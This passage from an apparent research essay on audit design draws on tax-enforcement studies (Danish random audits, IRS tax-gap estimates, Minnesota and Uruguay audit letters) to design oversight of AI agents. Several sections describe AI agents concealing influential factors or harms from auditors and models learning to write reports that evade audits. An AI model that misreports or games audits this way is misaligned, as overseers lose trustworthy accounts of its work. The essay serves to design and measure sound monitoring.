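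Noise in the tests causes the problem. Suppose changing a factor alters the answer half the time, and the verifier runs three tests. An honest rating of 0.5 can never match the result exactly, because three tests can give only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The score deducts the squared error, so the honest rating loses 0.083 points on average whenever the verifier tests the factor. A rating of 0 loses nothing, because the verifier then doesn't test the factor. If the verifier tested the factor regardless of its rating, a rating of 0 would lose 0.333 points on average and the honest rating would score better.

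Zhang and colleagues used data from 4,000 answers to simulate an agent that always picks the best-scoring report. When the audit probability was proportional to the rating, the agent gave a rating of zero to 36.9 percent of all factors although they had influenced the answer. It rated the other 63.1 percent truthfully, but these appear to be factors with no influence to hide. If so, the agent concealed nearly everything that mattered. When a bonus was added for each reported factor that the verifier tested, the agent instead claimed influence for factors that had none. An overseer who rewards agents for each fault they admit should expect them to invent some.

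The simulated agent reported about 98 percent of factors truthfully when the verifier assigned 10 percent of its audit budget without regard to the ratings, and all of them when the verifier assigned the whole budget that way.

The 10 percent figure does not apply generally. Under the paper's formula, if every factor alters the answer half the time and gets three tests, the floor must exceed 25 percent for honesty to beat complete silence. With ten tests per factor, about 9 percent is enough, so more accurate audits allow a smaller floor. The formula compares honesty only with complete silence, and the paper relies on simulation to rule out partial distortions.

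Real language models followed the incentive mainly when the researchers stated it explicitly. Five commercial models chose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed each option's expected reward, the models switched almost perfectly between hiding and honesty as the audit rule changed. This was a weak test, because the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown. When given only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often under report-independent audits. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their behaviour moved in the predicted direction. Models that cannot deduce the best strategy from a description might still learn it in training.

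Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar floor for a learned auditor but have not tested it. A judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither the auditor nor the model it audits would know in advance which unflagged answers the judge will review. Both would lose points if the judge found an error the auditor missed, so the auditor could not earn its reward by flagging nothing. Any estimate of the overall error rate from these reviews has to correct for the selection. If the random share is 5 percent, for example, each unflagged answer the judge reviews represents 20 unflagged answers.

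A floor removes the extra advantage the audit rule gives to silence, but the agent still has its original reason to hide. Suppose the purchasing agent files 1,000 reports, 50 of which disclose a problem, and the overseer can run 100 audits. If the overseer audits all 50 disclosures and a random 50 of the other reports, a silent report has about a 5 percent chance of being audited. At a detection rate of 60 percent, deterrence would still require a penalty well over 100 points. The overseer would do better to move most of the disclosure audits to the silent reports.

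### Rules that survive the worst case

An audit rule can be compatible with both honesty and mass lying. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) judge each rule by its worst stable outcome, where stable means that no single person gains by changing their report.

In one of their examples, scaled here to dollars, half of the applicants for a benefit qualify for $1,000 and half for $2,000. A low-entitlement applicant who claims the higher sum loses $4,000 if an audit exposes the claim. Lying therefore yields $2,000 minus $4,000 times the audit probability, while honesty yields $1,000. Every low-entitlement applicant lies if the audit probability is below 25 percent, and none lies if it is above. Given the example's values for correct payments, the agency's average benefit per applicant jumps from $250 to almost $1,875 at this threshold. At exactly 25 percent, any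 mixture of lying and honesty could occur, so the agency should set the probability slightly higher.

Copies of one AI model could produce this kind of jump because they tend to respond alike. If an overseer slightly underestimates the gain from hiding, almost every copy might hide, so a margin above the calculated threshold is worth the extra resources.

When the number of audits is fixed, they deter lying less as more people lie. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the agency can carry out 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher sum and each faces a 40 percent chance of an audit, which is enough to keep them honest. If everyone claims the higher sum, each person's chance of an audit falls to 20 percent, and lying is profitable. Das and colleagues prove that no audit rule can exclude the second outcome unless the agency can carry out more than 250 audits, a quarter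 of the number of applicants. An overseer of AI agents with a fixed audit team has the same weakness if many agents begin to hide misbehavior at once.

Their results on penalties show how much commitment matters. An agency that doubles the penalty can save money by halving its audits without changing anyone's behaviour. Auditing also fell when the penalty rose in the solver–auditor game, but a fifth of the answers there stayed dishonest. They also find that a simple fixed rule does as well as adjusting audit probabilities to the overall pattern of reports, provided that audits have a cost but no fixed budget and that penalties do not grow proportionally faster than benefits.

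### Choosing audits by prediction

Caspi, Goldin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions*, derive how an authority should act on predictions of who has underpaid. They value one more audit in a group of similar taxpayers by what it should recover, minus its cost to the authority and the burden on the taxpayer, plus the extra tax that people report because audits have become more likely. The best audit rate for the group is

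*p* = *Tε* / (*Tε*(1 + *ρ*) − *D*)

*T* is the average tax that the group reports. The response *ε* is the percentage rise in reported tax when the audit probability rises by 1 percent, *ρ* is the fine per dollar of evaded tax, and *D* is the value of an audit before counting deterrence. If *T* is $10,000, *ε* is 0.1, the fine is 20 percent, and each audit loses $4,000 before counting deterrence, the best audit rate is 19 percent. The IRS in the inspection game would not audit this group, because it counts only what each audit recovers. Picking the cases with the highest predicted recovery also ignores the people whom audits keep honest.

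Some groups should not be audited under this formula. Wage earners may have almost nothing to hide, and in other groups audits may be unable to uncover the evasion. Always auditing a particular report is also wasteful if taxpayers can tell that it will be audited, because only honest people would then file it and the audits would recover nothing.

In Caspi and colleagues' model, when two groups have the same predicted recovery, the tax authority should audit more in the group where recoveries vary more. This is because an unexpectedly large recovery usually comes from someone richer than they appeared, and Caspi and colleagues assume that society values a dollar less in richer hands. This reason does not apply to AI agents, because an agent's score is not income. Their model also implies that better data are more valuable to the authority the more they help it identify worthwhile audits,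 and this result still applies to AI agents.

Using predictions to choose whom to audit creates new ways to evade audits. According to Caltech, the IRS keeps its scoring formula secret. Secrecy probably helps less against a model in training, which can learn evasive wording without seeing the formula. An overseer could base predictions on facts that the agent cannot alter, such as the supplier's identity or the size of the order. It could also choose a share of audits at random, which would give every case a minimum chance of being audited and provide a representative sample for measurement.

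### Paying for audits or for information

An authority can also divide a limited budget between audits and more accurate third-party reporting, as in Kuchumova's 2017 model, described in *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026). Accurate reports help the authority direct audits to the right people. They are less useful when it already audits many returns, because the audits would reveal the same facts.

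Hämäläinen and colleagues study information that taxpayers supply and can falsify. In their model, firms report a profit and a category, such as whether an expense counts as research. The authority audits firms that report profits below a cutoff, which differs between categories. A firm in a strict category can then claim to belong to a lenient one and lower its reported profit at the same time. To stop this, the authority has to verify every report below the highest cutoff, either with a full profit audit or with a cheaper check of the category.

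They estimate the stakes in a calibrated simulation where a category check costs 3 percent as much as a profit audit.

| How the authority uses the categories | Tax gap |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.151 |
| Uses them, and firms report them truthfully | 0.140 |
| Uses them and verifies them | 0.148 |
| Uses them without verification | 0.186 |

Having to verify the categories eliminates about two thirds of the possible gain, even though each check costs little. Trusting the categories without checks makes the tax gap 23 percent larger than ignoring the categories would. These results come from one simulation, and the sizes of the effects would differ elsewhere, but the ranking of the three approaches follows from the model.

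The same problem arises if the purchasing agent labels its own orders "routine" or "high-risk" and the overseer audits mainly the high-risk ones. The agent can escape most audits by calling a risky order routine. The overseer should use the labels to choose audits only if it has a quick way to check the orders labeled routine, such as comparing the supplier and the product with a list that the agent cannot edit.

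## Random audits and what they miss

To set audit rates, an overseer needs to know how much agents hide and what share of it audits find. Tax authorities need the same two numbers for taxpayers. Ordinary audits don't show how much taxpayers hide overall, because examiners pick returns that look suspicious, and errors on those returns reveal little about the rest. Auditing a random sample of returns avoids this selection problem, but examiners can miss hidden income on a randomly chosen return as easily as on any other, so random audits measure only the evasion that examiners can find.

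### The Danish experiment

Kleven and colleagues worked with SKAT, the Danish tax authority, on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. In 2007, SKAT set out to audit a random half of them thoroughly and chose not to audit the other half.

Danish records let the researchers separate third-party-reported income from self-reported income with unusual precision. SKAT sends taxpayers a return filled in with what employers, banks and others have reported, and that return stands unless the taxpayer changes it. For each line, the researchers could compare the third party's figure, the taxpayer's and the auditor's. Suppose an employer reports wages of 100, the employee files 80, and the auditor concludes the true figure is 110. The researchers would count 20 as evasion on third-party-reported income and the other 10 as evasion on self-reported income.

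Under this rule, wages that an employer and a worker agree to keep off the books count as self-reported income if an auditor finds them. If the auditor doesn't find them, they are missing from the results entirely. A low evasion rate on third-party-reported income is therefore no evidence that collusion is rare.

The auditors found that Danes had underreported their net income by 1.8 percent. Third parties reported about 95 percent of income, and the evasion rate on that income was 0.2 or 0.3 percent, depending on the measure. The other 5 percent of income accounted for 87 percent of the evasion the auditors found.

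The researchers acknowledge that the 37 percent evasion rate on self-reported income may be exaggerated. They divided evasion by net self-reported income, which is small because losses and deductions almost cancel out the positive amounts. On positive self-reported income alone, the rate was 15.8 percent, still about 80 times the rate on positive income that third parties reported. The abstract of the version that Kleven and colleagues published in 2011 gives no percentages and calls the evasion rate "close to zero" for third-party-reported income and "substantial" for self-reported income.

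The self-employed are a useful comparison because many have both self-reported income and income reported by third parties. They evaded 11.6 percent of the first kind but only 0.9 percent of the second, so the difference is hard to attribute to the character of people who run businesses. When Kleven and colleagues compared morale with opportunity, the presence and size of self-reported income, together with SKAT's computer warnings, explained about 17 percent of the variation in who underreported, while social and economic characteristics explained about 2 percent. However, SKAT had not assigned third-party reporting at random, so other differences between the two kinds of income could account for part of the gap.

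SKAT did assign the next part of the experiment at random. About a month before the filing deadline in May 2008, it sent letters to employees in both the audited and the unaudited group. It told one third of each group that it would certainly audit their next return, told another third that it would audit half of the people who got the same letter, and sent the last third no letter. About 17 percent of taxpayers had already changed their returns by then, but everyone could make further changes until the deadline. SKAT then carried out the audits it had announced, but less thoroughly than the previous year's, so the researchers measured the effect of the letters by what people filed rather than by what the second audits found.

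Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and the letter saying an audit was certain had a larger effect than the one saying there was a 50 percent chance. Neither the audits nor the letters changed how much third-party-reported income people declared, which is consistent with undeclared wages already having a probability of detection close to 1.

A letter from the tax authority, SKAT, might also work as a reminder, whatever audit probability it states. Comparing the two versions of the letter helps to separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the probability, because both reminded people about SKAT and only the stated probability differed. The experiment is less informative about small changes in audit rates, since 50 and 100 percent are both far above the chance of an audit that a taxpayer normally faces.

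### The US tax gap by type of income

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts it at $696 billion, of which $381 billion comes from individuals who understated their income tax on returns they filed on time. The IRS groups the income behind this shortfall by "visibility", meaning the extent to which third parties report it or withhold tax from it.

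| Third-party reporting | Main kinds of income | Tax gap, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with withholding | Wages | $9 billion |
| Substantial, without withholding | Pensions, Social Security, dividends, interest | $22 billion |
| Some | Partnerships, capital gains | $71 billion |
| Little or none | Sole proprietors, rents, farms | $179 billion |

Most of the rest comes from tax credits and deductions. Sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses such as the plumber's, account for $117 billion, 13 times as much as all wage earners. People misreport 1 percent of the income in the first row, 6 percent in the second and 55 percent in the last.

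These percentages are based on random audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS's National Research Program conducts them. The program groups taxpayers by income and the credits they claim, then draws a random sample from each group, about 15,000 returns a year in total, though fewer in recent years. Examiners go through these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit concentrates on particular issues. Statisticians then weight the results to represent the whole country.

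The IRS adds an estimate of what the examiners missed and projects the total forward from the 2014–2016 returns. Johnson reports that the IRS delayed an update due in the fall of 2025, and according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*, the update had still not appeared in mid-November 2026. The latest official figures therefore rely on returns that are about ten years old.

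The American 55 percent and the Danish 37 percent measure different things. The IRS adds up profits and losses without letting them cancel, so its rate is more comparable to the Danish 15.8 percent. Unlike the Danish rates, the American rate also includes evasion that examiners did not find.

An older American estimate shows how large that last adjustment can be. For 1992, the IRS put underreporting at 13.2 percent of the tax due, after multiplying what examiners had found by 3.28. Kleven and colleagues calculate that without the multiplier, the figure would have been around 4 percent, compared with 2.4 percent in Denmark. More than two thirds of the American estimate was therefore evasion that nobody had observed. The multiplier came from a 1976 survey of taxpayers, and the researchers point out that answers to questions about undetected evasion are likely to be very noisy.

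### Estimating what examiners miss

The IRS now uses detection-controlled estimation, which Feinstein developed in papers from 1990 and 1991. It relies on some examiners finding more than others.

Suppose two examiners each audit 200 randomly assigned plumbers. The first finds an average of $3,000 of hidden income per return, and the second finds $1,500. The two groups should have hidden about the same amount, so the second examiner probably missed at least half of it. If the first examiner found everything, the true average is $3,000, and the IRS should multiply the examiners' combined average of $2,250 by 1.33. If the first examiner found only 60 percent, the true average is $5,000 and the right multiplier is 2.2.

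Comparing examiners shows how good they are relative to each other, but not what share of hidden income the better one detects. Feinstein's method estimates two equations together. One relates the amount hidden to the taxpayer's characteristics, such as income and occupation, and the other relates the share detected to the examiner. The amount an audit finds is the amount hidden multiplied by the share detected. Estimating an absolute detection rate from relative skill therefore requires assumptions about how hidden income and detection vary, which the audit data can only partly test.

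The method is also weak when all examiners miss the same things. If none of them ever finds a certain kind of hidden account, there is no difference between examiners from which to estimate what they missed. Johnson, who was the IRS's chief data and analytics officer when it made the 2022 projections, asked Congress in 2021 for better measurement of noncompliance that audits do not detect. The IRS publishes no standard errors for its projections and acknowledges that they do not fully cover partnerships and similar businesses, foreign activity, illegal activity or digital assets.

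Other official estimates suggest how much evasion random audits may miss. According to CRFB's *Primer*, a guide from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, IRS commissioner Charles Rettig said in 2021 that the true tax gap could be as large as $1 trillion a year if it included sources such as cryptocurrency trading and foreign income, while the official estimate then was $441 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates in *Tax Fraud* (2026) that fraud alone amounts to between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, a range based partly on simulations of undetected fraud.

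### Leaked records and evasion by the rich

A tax examiner can compare a plumber's bank deposits with his invoices. But if no document mentions a Swiss account, the examiner has little reason to look for one and may have no power to see it. To study such accounts, researchers need information the holders did not expect anyone to obtain.

In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman matched names in leaked customer lists from offshore financial institutions to official wealth records in Scandinavia. They estimated that the richest 0.01 percent of households evaded about 25 percent of the tax they owed, whereas random audits had detected less than 5 percent at every level of wealth. The 25 percent figure is an extrapolation that assumes customers in the leaks resemble people who hide money elsewhere, but that assumption would have to be very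 wrong to bring the estimate down to what the audits found.

John Guyton, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues tested American random audits more directly in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021). After a crackdown on offshore evasion, many Americans disclosed foreign accounts, including some who had been randomly audited not long before. In more than 90 percent of those audits, the examiner had not discovered that the person had foreign assets to report. The detection rate for this kind of evasion was therefore probably below 10 percent, even in the IRS's most thorough audits.

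Guyton and his co-authors explain the pattern with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost for better concealment. A plumber hiding $10,000 won't pay a lawyer to set up a foreign company, but someone hiding $5 million might, especially since the IRS audits the rich more often. Frequent audits at the top can push evasion into forms that audits don't find. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that people in the bottom half of the income distribution fail to report 7 percent of their income, and the top 1 percent more than 20 percent. Sophisticated evasion that random audits miss accounts for 6 percentage points of the top 1 percent's figure.

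The fixed cost may matter even more for AI agents. Each rich taxpayer has to pay a lawyer, but once a model has learned in training to write reports that get past auditors, every copy of it can do the same without further training.

### Auditing to catch and auditing to measure

Random audits also take examiners' time away from suspicious returns, because most random audits fall on people who have done little or nothing wrong. The IRS therefore runs two separate programs, using random audits to estimate the tax gap and train its selection formula, and targeted audits to collect money. It does not use the targeted audits to estimate individual misreporting.

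Henderson and colleagues, some of them IRS researchers, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew what an audit of every return would have recorded. Each year, an algorithm could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It received the results a year later, retrained its prediction model and estimated the average underpayment across all returns. The researchers repeated this 20 times with different subsets of the data.

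| How the algorithm chose returns | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted, plus a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, weighted towards high predictions | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

The average error is how far off the estimates were across all 20 repetitions, and the spread is how much they varied between repetitions. Auditing the returns with the highest predictions brought in more than three times as much tax as auditing at random. Only 36.5 percent of the audits chosen by prediction found less than $200, compared with 53.1 percent of the random ones. But the model's estimate for everyone else was off by about a sixth, because it was trained mostly on returns it had predicted to be bad.

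The last row is the researchers' own method. It sorts returns into bands by predicted underpayment, picks a band at random, with higher bands more likely to be picked, and then picks a random return from that band. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the researchers can weight each finding by the inverse of that chance. The weighting removes the bias in principle, and the method gives up little revenue, but a few heavily weighted returns can change the estimate a lot.

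Henderson and colleagues consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes. In their results, however, the third method came closest to the truth in a typical repetition, because its bias was moderate and its estimates varied little. An overseer of AI agents might reasonably prefer it for a monthly estimate. But the bias can grow unnoticed when agents change what they hide, and only the randomly selected audits could reveal that.

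All four methods share a limitation that the table does not show. The researchers tested them against what IRS examiners recorded and left out the usual corrections for evasion that examiners miss. An estimate can therefore match the records perfectly and still omit every offshore account. A model that learns from such records will also tend to send examiners back to the kinds of evasion they already know how to find. An AI auditor that learns from previously discovered harms would have the same weakness.

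### Counting the hidden harms of AI agents

Suppose a company picks 1,000 runs of its purchasing agent at random, and auditors find 12 hidden harms. Unless the company knows what share of hidden harms its auditors catch, it knows only that those runs probably contained at least 12.

It can measure that rate in a way that is hard for a tax authority. Its staff take 50 other runs and plant a hidden harm in each, for example by switching an order to an uncertified supplier and deleting any mention of the switch from the agent's report. They mix these runs in with the rest without telling the auditors which ones they are. If the auditors find 30 of the 50, the detection rate is 60 percent, and the estimate for the 1,000 random runs is 12 / 0.6 = 20 hidden harms. Feinstein's comparison of examiners can't provide this absolute rate without further assumptions.

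The estimate of 20 is imprecise because both samples are small. Chance alone leaves a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 37. Even if 1,000 random audits found no harms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5 per 1,000 runs, assuming the same detection rate. That would be about 500 hidden harms in 100,000 runs.

False alarms make the estimate too high. If auditors wrongly report a hidden harm in 0.5 percent of clean runs, about 5 of the 12 findings are mistakes, and the estimate drops from 20 to about 12. The company should therefore confirm each finding and include runs it knows to be clean in the audit.

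A more serious problem is that planted harms may be easier to find than real ones. Staff can plant only the kinds of concealment they have thought of. They may also leave traces when they plant a harm, such as a log entry that no longer matches a later payment, whereas an agent that hides something during the run can keep the rest of its account consistent. And if training has penalized the harms that auditors found, the harms that remain are disproportionately ones that auditors miss.

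Suppose auditors find 70 percent of careless omissions but only 20 percent of carefully concealed harms. The staff planted 40 careless omissions and 10 concealed harms, so the auditors found 28 omissions and 2 concealed harms, or 30 of the 50. But the real harms in the 1,000 runs were 10 careless omissions and 25 concealed harms. The auditors found 7 omissions and 5 concealed harms, the 12 harms in the example. The company therefore estimates 20 harms when there were 35.

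If the company had calculated a separate detection rate for each kind, it would have got the right answer, 7 / 0.7 + 5 / 0.2 = 35. It should plant harms with several methods of concealment, record which method each real finding used, and add new methods as agents change. This doesn't help with methods that nobody has thought of, a problem the IRS had with many offshore accounts. The estimate of 20 would instead be too high if staff planted only very elaborate concealments and the agents mostly just forgot to mention things.

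A company can also have two auditors check the same runs independently. Suppose one finds 9 harms and the other finds 8, with 5 in common. The second auditor found 5 of the first one's 9, a detection rate of 56 percent. If its 8 finds are 56 percent of all the harms, there are about 14 in total, well below the estimate of 20 from the planted harms. One likely reason for the gap is that the auditors tend to miss the same harms, and two copies of one AI model would be especially prone to that.

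The closest equivalent to a leaked customer list is information that reaches the company from outside, such as through a customer complaint or a safety inspector's visit to a supplier. The company can go back to its audits of the runs involved and count how many found the harm, as Guyton and his co-authors did with people who disclosed foreign accounts. If outsiders expose 8 harms in the 1,000 audited runs and the auditors caught only 2, the detection rate for harms of that kind is nearer 25 percent than 60. A 25 percent rate, applied to all 12 findings, would raise the estimate to 48. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and outsiders notice only harms that affect them, but neither the agent nor the people who planted the test harms chose these cases.

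## Field experiments with audits and audit threats

A random audit measures what people reported before they knew they would be audited. To find out whether audits also change what people report, researchers have worked with tax authorities that warned some taxpayers about audits, and have tracked audited taxpayers in later years. Most of the evidence shows that audits and warnings raise reported income. But some high earners in Minnesota seem to have reported less after a warning, and firms in Uruguay responded to a warning but largely ignored the audit probability it stated.

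### A certain audit in Minnesota

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers a letter saying that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and that it might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the change in the recipients' income and state tax from 1993 to 1994 with the change in a control group of about 3,400 taxpayers who got no letter.

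The department deliberately included many "high-risk" taxpayers, who had business or farm income and made their own advance tax payments because withholding didn't cover what they owed.

| Group | Extra income reported | Extra state tax paid |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes up to $100,000 | $1,131 | $87 |
| High-risk taxpayers in that group | $2,004 | $186 |
| Other taxpayers in that group | $670 | $36 |
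| Incomes above $100,000 | −$1,945 | −$288 |

The $186 increase is almost 10 percent of what similar people in the control group paid. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod take the increase as a sign that people had been underreporting. The sample had a disproportionate number of high-risk taxpayers, and when Coleman reweighted it to match the state's population, the increase fell to $41, which could be due to chance. A more precise measure, the balance due at filing, still showed a clear effect of $51.

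The control group heard nothing from the department, so some of the response may have been to being contacted at all rather than to the threat of an audit. To check this, the department sent 600 other people a letter that listed only its phone numbers. The letter had no significant effect, but Coleman concedes that the group was too small to reveal one.

The averages for high earners are almost useless because their incomes vary so much from year to year. The −$1,945 has a standard error of nearly $30,000. A rank-based test, which a few huge incomes cannot dominate, found that the letter lowered reported income in this group. Yet 21 percent of the high earners who got the letter declared certain additions to their income, such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13 percent of the controls. Coleman therefore calls their reaction mixed. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998),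 in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, write more strongly that high earners' reported income "fell sharply". Only 582 high earners took part, including the controls, so the finding needs support from beyond this experiment.

Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers saw the audit as a negotiation and the return as an opening bid. Suppose a business owner earned $200,000, and an examiner who has seen the books argues for $210,000. They settle halfway between that figure and the one on the return. Reporting $180,000 then leads to a settlement of $195,000, and reporting $160,000 leads to $185,000. Normally, reporting less also makes an audit more likely, which gives the owner a reason not to do it, but that reason disappears once an audit is certain.

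This strategy works only if the examiner gives weight to the reported figure and the penalty is too small to cancel the gain. It fails if the examiner works out the income from bank records and ignores the return. An overseer of AI agents could create the same problem by letting its auditor compromise between the agent's account of a harm and the auditor's own.

### Audit messages in Uruguay

Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, sent everyone a letter to avoid the problem of a control group that receives none. Working with Uruguay's tax authority, they studied value added tax (VAT), a sales tax that firms collect and pass on. At the time, the authority had no software to match one firm's invoices with another's. It could check the paper invoices only in an audit, so the chance of an audit should have mattered a great deal.

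In August 2015, the authority sent certified letters to about 20,000 small and medium-sized firms. In the main sample, 2,064 firms received a routine letter and 10,272 received the same letter with two added figures: the chance that the authority would audit this year's returns within the next three years, and the typical penalty for evasion. The researchers calculated each pair of figures from a random sample of 50 similar firms. Because the samples were small, the figures varied randomly. One firm might read that the chance of an audit was 8 percent and a similar firm that it was 15 percent, though each figure was accurate for its sample.

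Firms that received the figures paid 7.0 percent more VAT over the next year than firms with the routine letter. Bérgolo and colleagues compare this with an estimated evasion rate of 26 percent, which would mean evasion fell by roughly a quarter. Payments of other taxes also rose, by 8.6 percent, so the firms had not simply moved their evasion to another tax. In the second year the effect on VAT was half as large and no longer statistically significant.

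Firms told that their audit probability was near 2 percent raised their payments about as much as firms told it was near 25 percent, and the stated penalty didn't matter either. Each extra percentage point of stated audit probability changed payments by an estimated −0.06 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.41. Under the researchers' preferred version of the Allingham–Sandmo model, payments should have risen by about 4.5 percent.

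Firms may not have believed the letters. In a survey nine months later, firms' beliefs differed by only about 0.4 points for each one-point difference in the stated probability, and that estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero. Bérgolo and colleagues show that their preferred version fails even if firms adjusted their beliefs by only a tenth of a point. Under the same assumption, though, the version with the lowest prediction they calculate, 3.3 percent, would survive the test. They also had to add an assumption to every version to stop it from predicting total evasion. The preferred version assumes that firms face a 57.5 percent chance of detection by some route other than an audit.

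The survey produced a second puzzle for the model. Firms that had received no audit information put their chance of an audit within three years at 40.7 percent on average, when the true figure was 11.7 percent. Firms that had received the figures put it at 35.2 percent. Firms seem to have learned from the letter that audits were rarer than they had thought, yet they paid more. Only about 500 firms answered these questions, but the model predicts that firms will pay less when they think an audit is less likely.

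In a separate test on about 4,000 firms that it considered risky, the authority told half that they had a 25 percent chance of an audit in the coming year and half that they had a 50 percent chance. It then committed to auditing them at those rates. The 50 percent group paid an estimated 5 percent more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bérgolo and colleagues treat this as further evidence that firms ignore probabilities, but it is weaker evidence than the main result, because 5 percent is not much less than the whole effect of the audit figures in the other sample. In Denmark, too, the letter that said an audit was certain worked somewhat better than the one that gave a 50 percent chance. People probably respond to the probability of an audit a little, but much less than the model predicts.

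The experiment in Uruguay casts doubt on the assumption that taxpayers calculate whether evasion pays, though it does not contradict the condition under which evasion does pay. Bérgolo and colleagues think that the mention of an audit frightens people into paying, as a scarecrow frightens birds. They reject the simpler explanation that the letter reminded firms about audits, because a reminder should wear off quickly and a reminder of a high audit probability should work better than a reminder of a low one. They did not measure fear in the firms, so they infer it from what the other explanations fail to cover. Whatever the cause, a tax authority cannot conclude from a successful warning letter that doubling the number of audits would bring in more money.

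### What audited taxpayers do next

An actual audit gives a taxpayer more information than a letter does. Real taxpayers are unsure of the audit rate, the penalty, and how much an examiner can find. In the basic model, they already know the audit rate and the penalty, so an audit should not change their behavior.

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) used a random audit programme that covered more than 53,000 returns from British taxpayers who file their own, about a third of all taxpayers. Audited people reported more tax for five years afterwards. For every pound that an audit recovered directly, this change in reporting brought in another £1.50 to £1.86, or 60 to 65 percent of the audit's total revenue. Only people whom the auditors had found in error reported more tax afterwards, and they were 36 percent of those audited, according to the British research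 institute IFS.

*Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) did the same for American taxpayers whom the IRS had audited at random between 2006 and 2009. *Deterrence and Beyond* (Costello, 2022) gives the main figures. Audited people reported 2.9 percent more taxable income on average, and the effect lasted at least six years. Over the first three years, reported wages rose by 1.4 percent and reported self-employment income by 13.1 percent. But the increase in self-employment income, which third parties don't report, shrank in the third year, and by the fifth and sixth years audited people were reporting less of it than comparable people who had never had an audit. People in the top fifth by income reported less in the year after the audit.

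Other studies find that compliance fell among people who were not billed for more tax after an audit. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, which also used random British audits, found that people whom the auditors judged compliant became less compliant afterwards, whereas Advani and colleagues found no response in this group. Costello describes a larger difference between those who were billed and those who were not among self-employed Americans whom the IRS had chosen for audit because of their returns.

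| Result of the audit | Reported income one year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner assessed extra tax | +64% | +44% |
| Examiner assessed no extra tax | −15% | −21% |

In Italy, *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* found that audits led to a lasting rise in reported income overall, but to no lasting rise among taxpayers whose audits ended without an additional assessment.

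These comparisons can mislead even when people are selected for audit at random, because who passes is not random. People who pass differ from people who fail, and their incomes might have developed differently anyway. Still, if some of the people who passed had been hiding something, one would expect their reported income to fall after a clean audit.

Suppose a plumber hides cash and doesn't know how good the examiners are. He thinks they are equally likely to be strong, finding 80 percent of hidden cash, or weak, finding 20 percent, so he expects a detection rate of 50 percent. He is then audited, and the examiner misses the cash. A weak examiner is four times as likely to miss it as a strong one, so he should now put the odds at four to one that examiners are weak, which lowers his estimate of the detection rate to 32 percent. If the examiner had found the cash, his estimate would have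 risen to 68 percent. A plumber with no hidden cash learns nothing about detection from an audit.

Companies may respond in a similar way, but more slowly. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American corporations gradually became more aggressive in avoiding tax for a few years after an audit, then cut back sharply. They consider this consistent with firms continually updating their estimate of the audit risk. Aggressive tax planning is not necessarily evasion, so the result is only indirect evidence about hidden income.

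### Face-to-face audits and audits by mail

Cheap, narrow audits could do harm if taxpayers conclude that examiners are weak when an audit misses something. The question has become pressing in the United States. In the 1990s, IRS examiners conducted more than 80 percent of audits in person. By 2023, about 85 percent were correspondence audits, in which the IRS asks by mail for documents on particular items. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) puts the average cost at $564 for an audit by mail and $6,418 for one conducted face to face.

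Many people don't recognise a correspondence audit, which is done by mail, as an audit. When researchers surveyed people the IRS had audited, most of those audited face to face reported the audit, but most of those audited by mail said they had not been audited. About 40 percent of people who receive the audit letters never answer them.

Beer and colleagues studied about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. For tax year 2014, the IRS audited more than 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by mail. The IRS had chosen whom to audit based on their returns, so the researchers reweighted the unaudited taxpayers to match the audited ones on over 200 characteristics, including the IRS's risk score. They compared how reported tax changed in the two groups. In the table, "early" audits began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return, and "late" audits began afterward.

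| Type of audit | Change in tax reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| Face to face, early | +42% ($2,500) on average over two years |
| Face to face, late | +21% ($1,600) |
| By mail, early | −3% ($71) in the first year, −6% ($127) in the second |
| By mail, late | +26% ($1,294) |

About half of all correspondence audits are early. The fall is small, but the results were similar for returns from 2010 to 2013, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single year.

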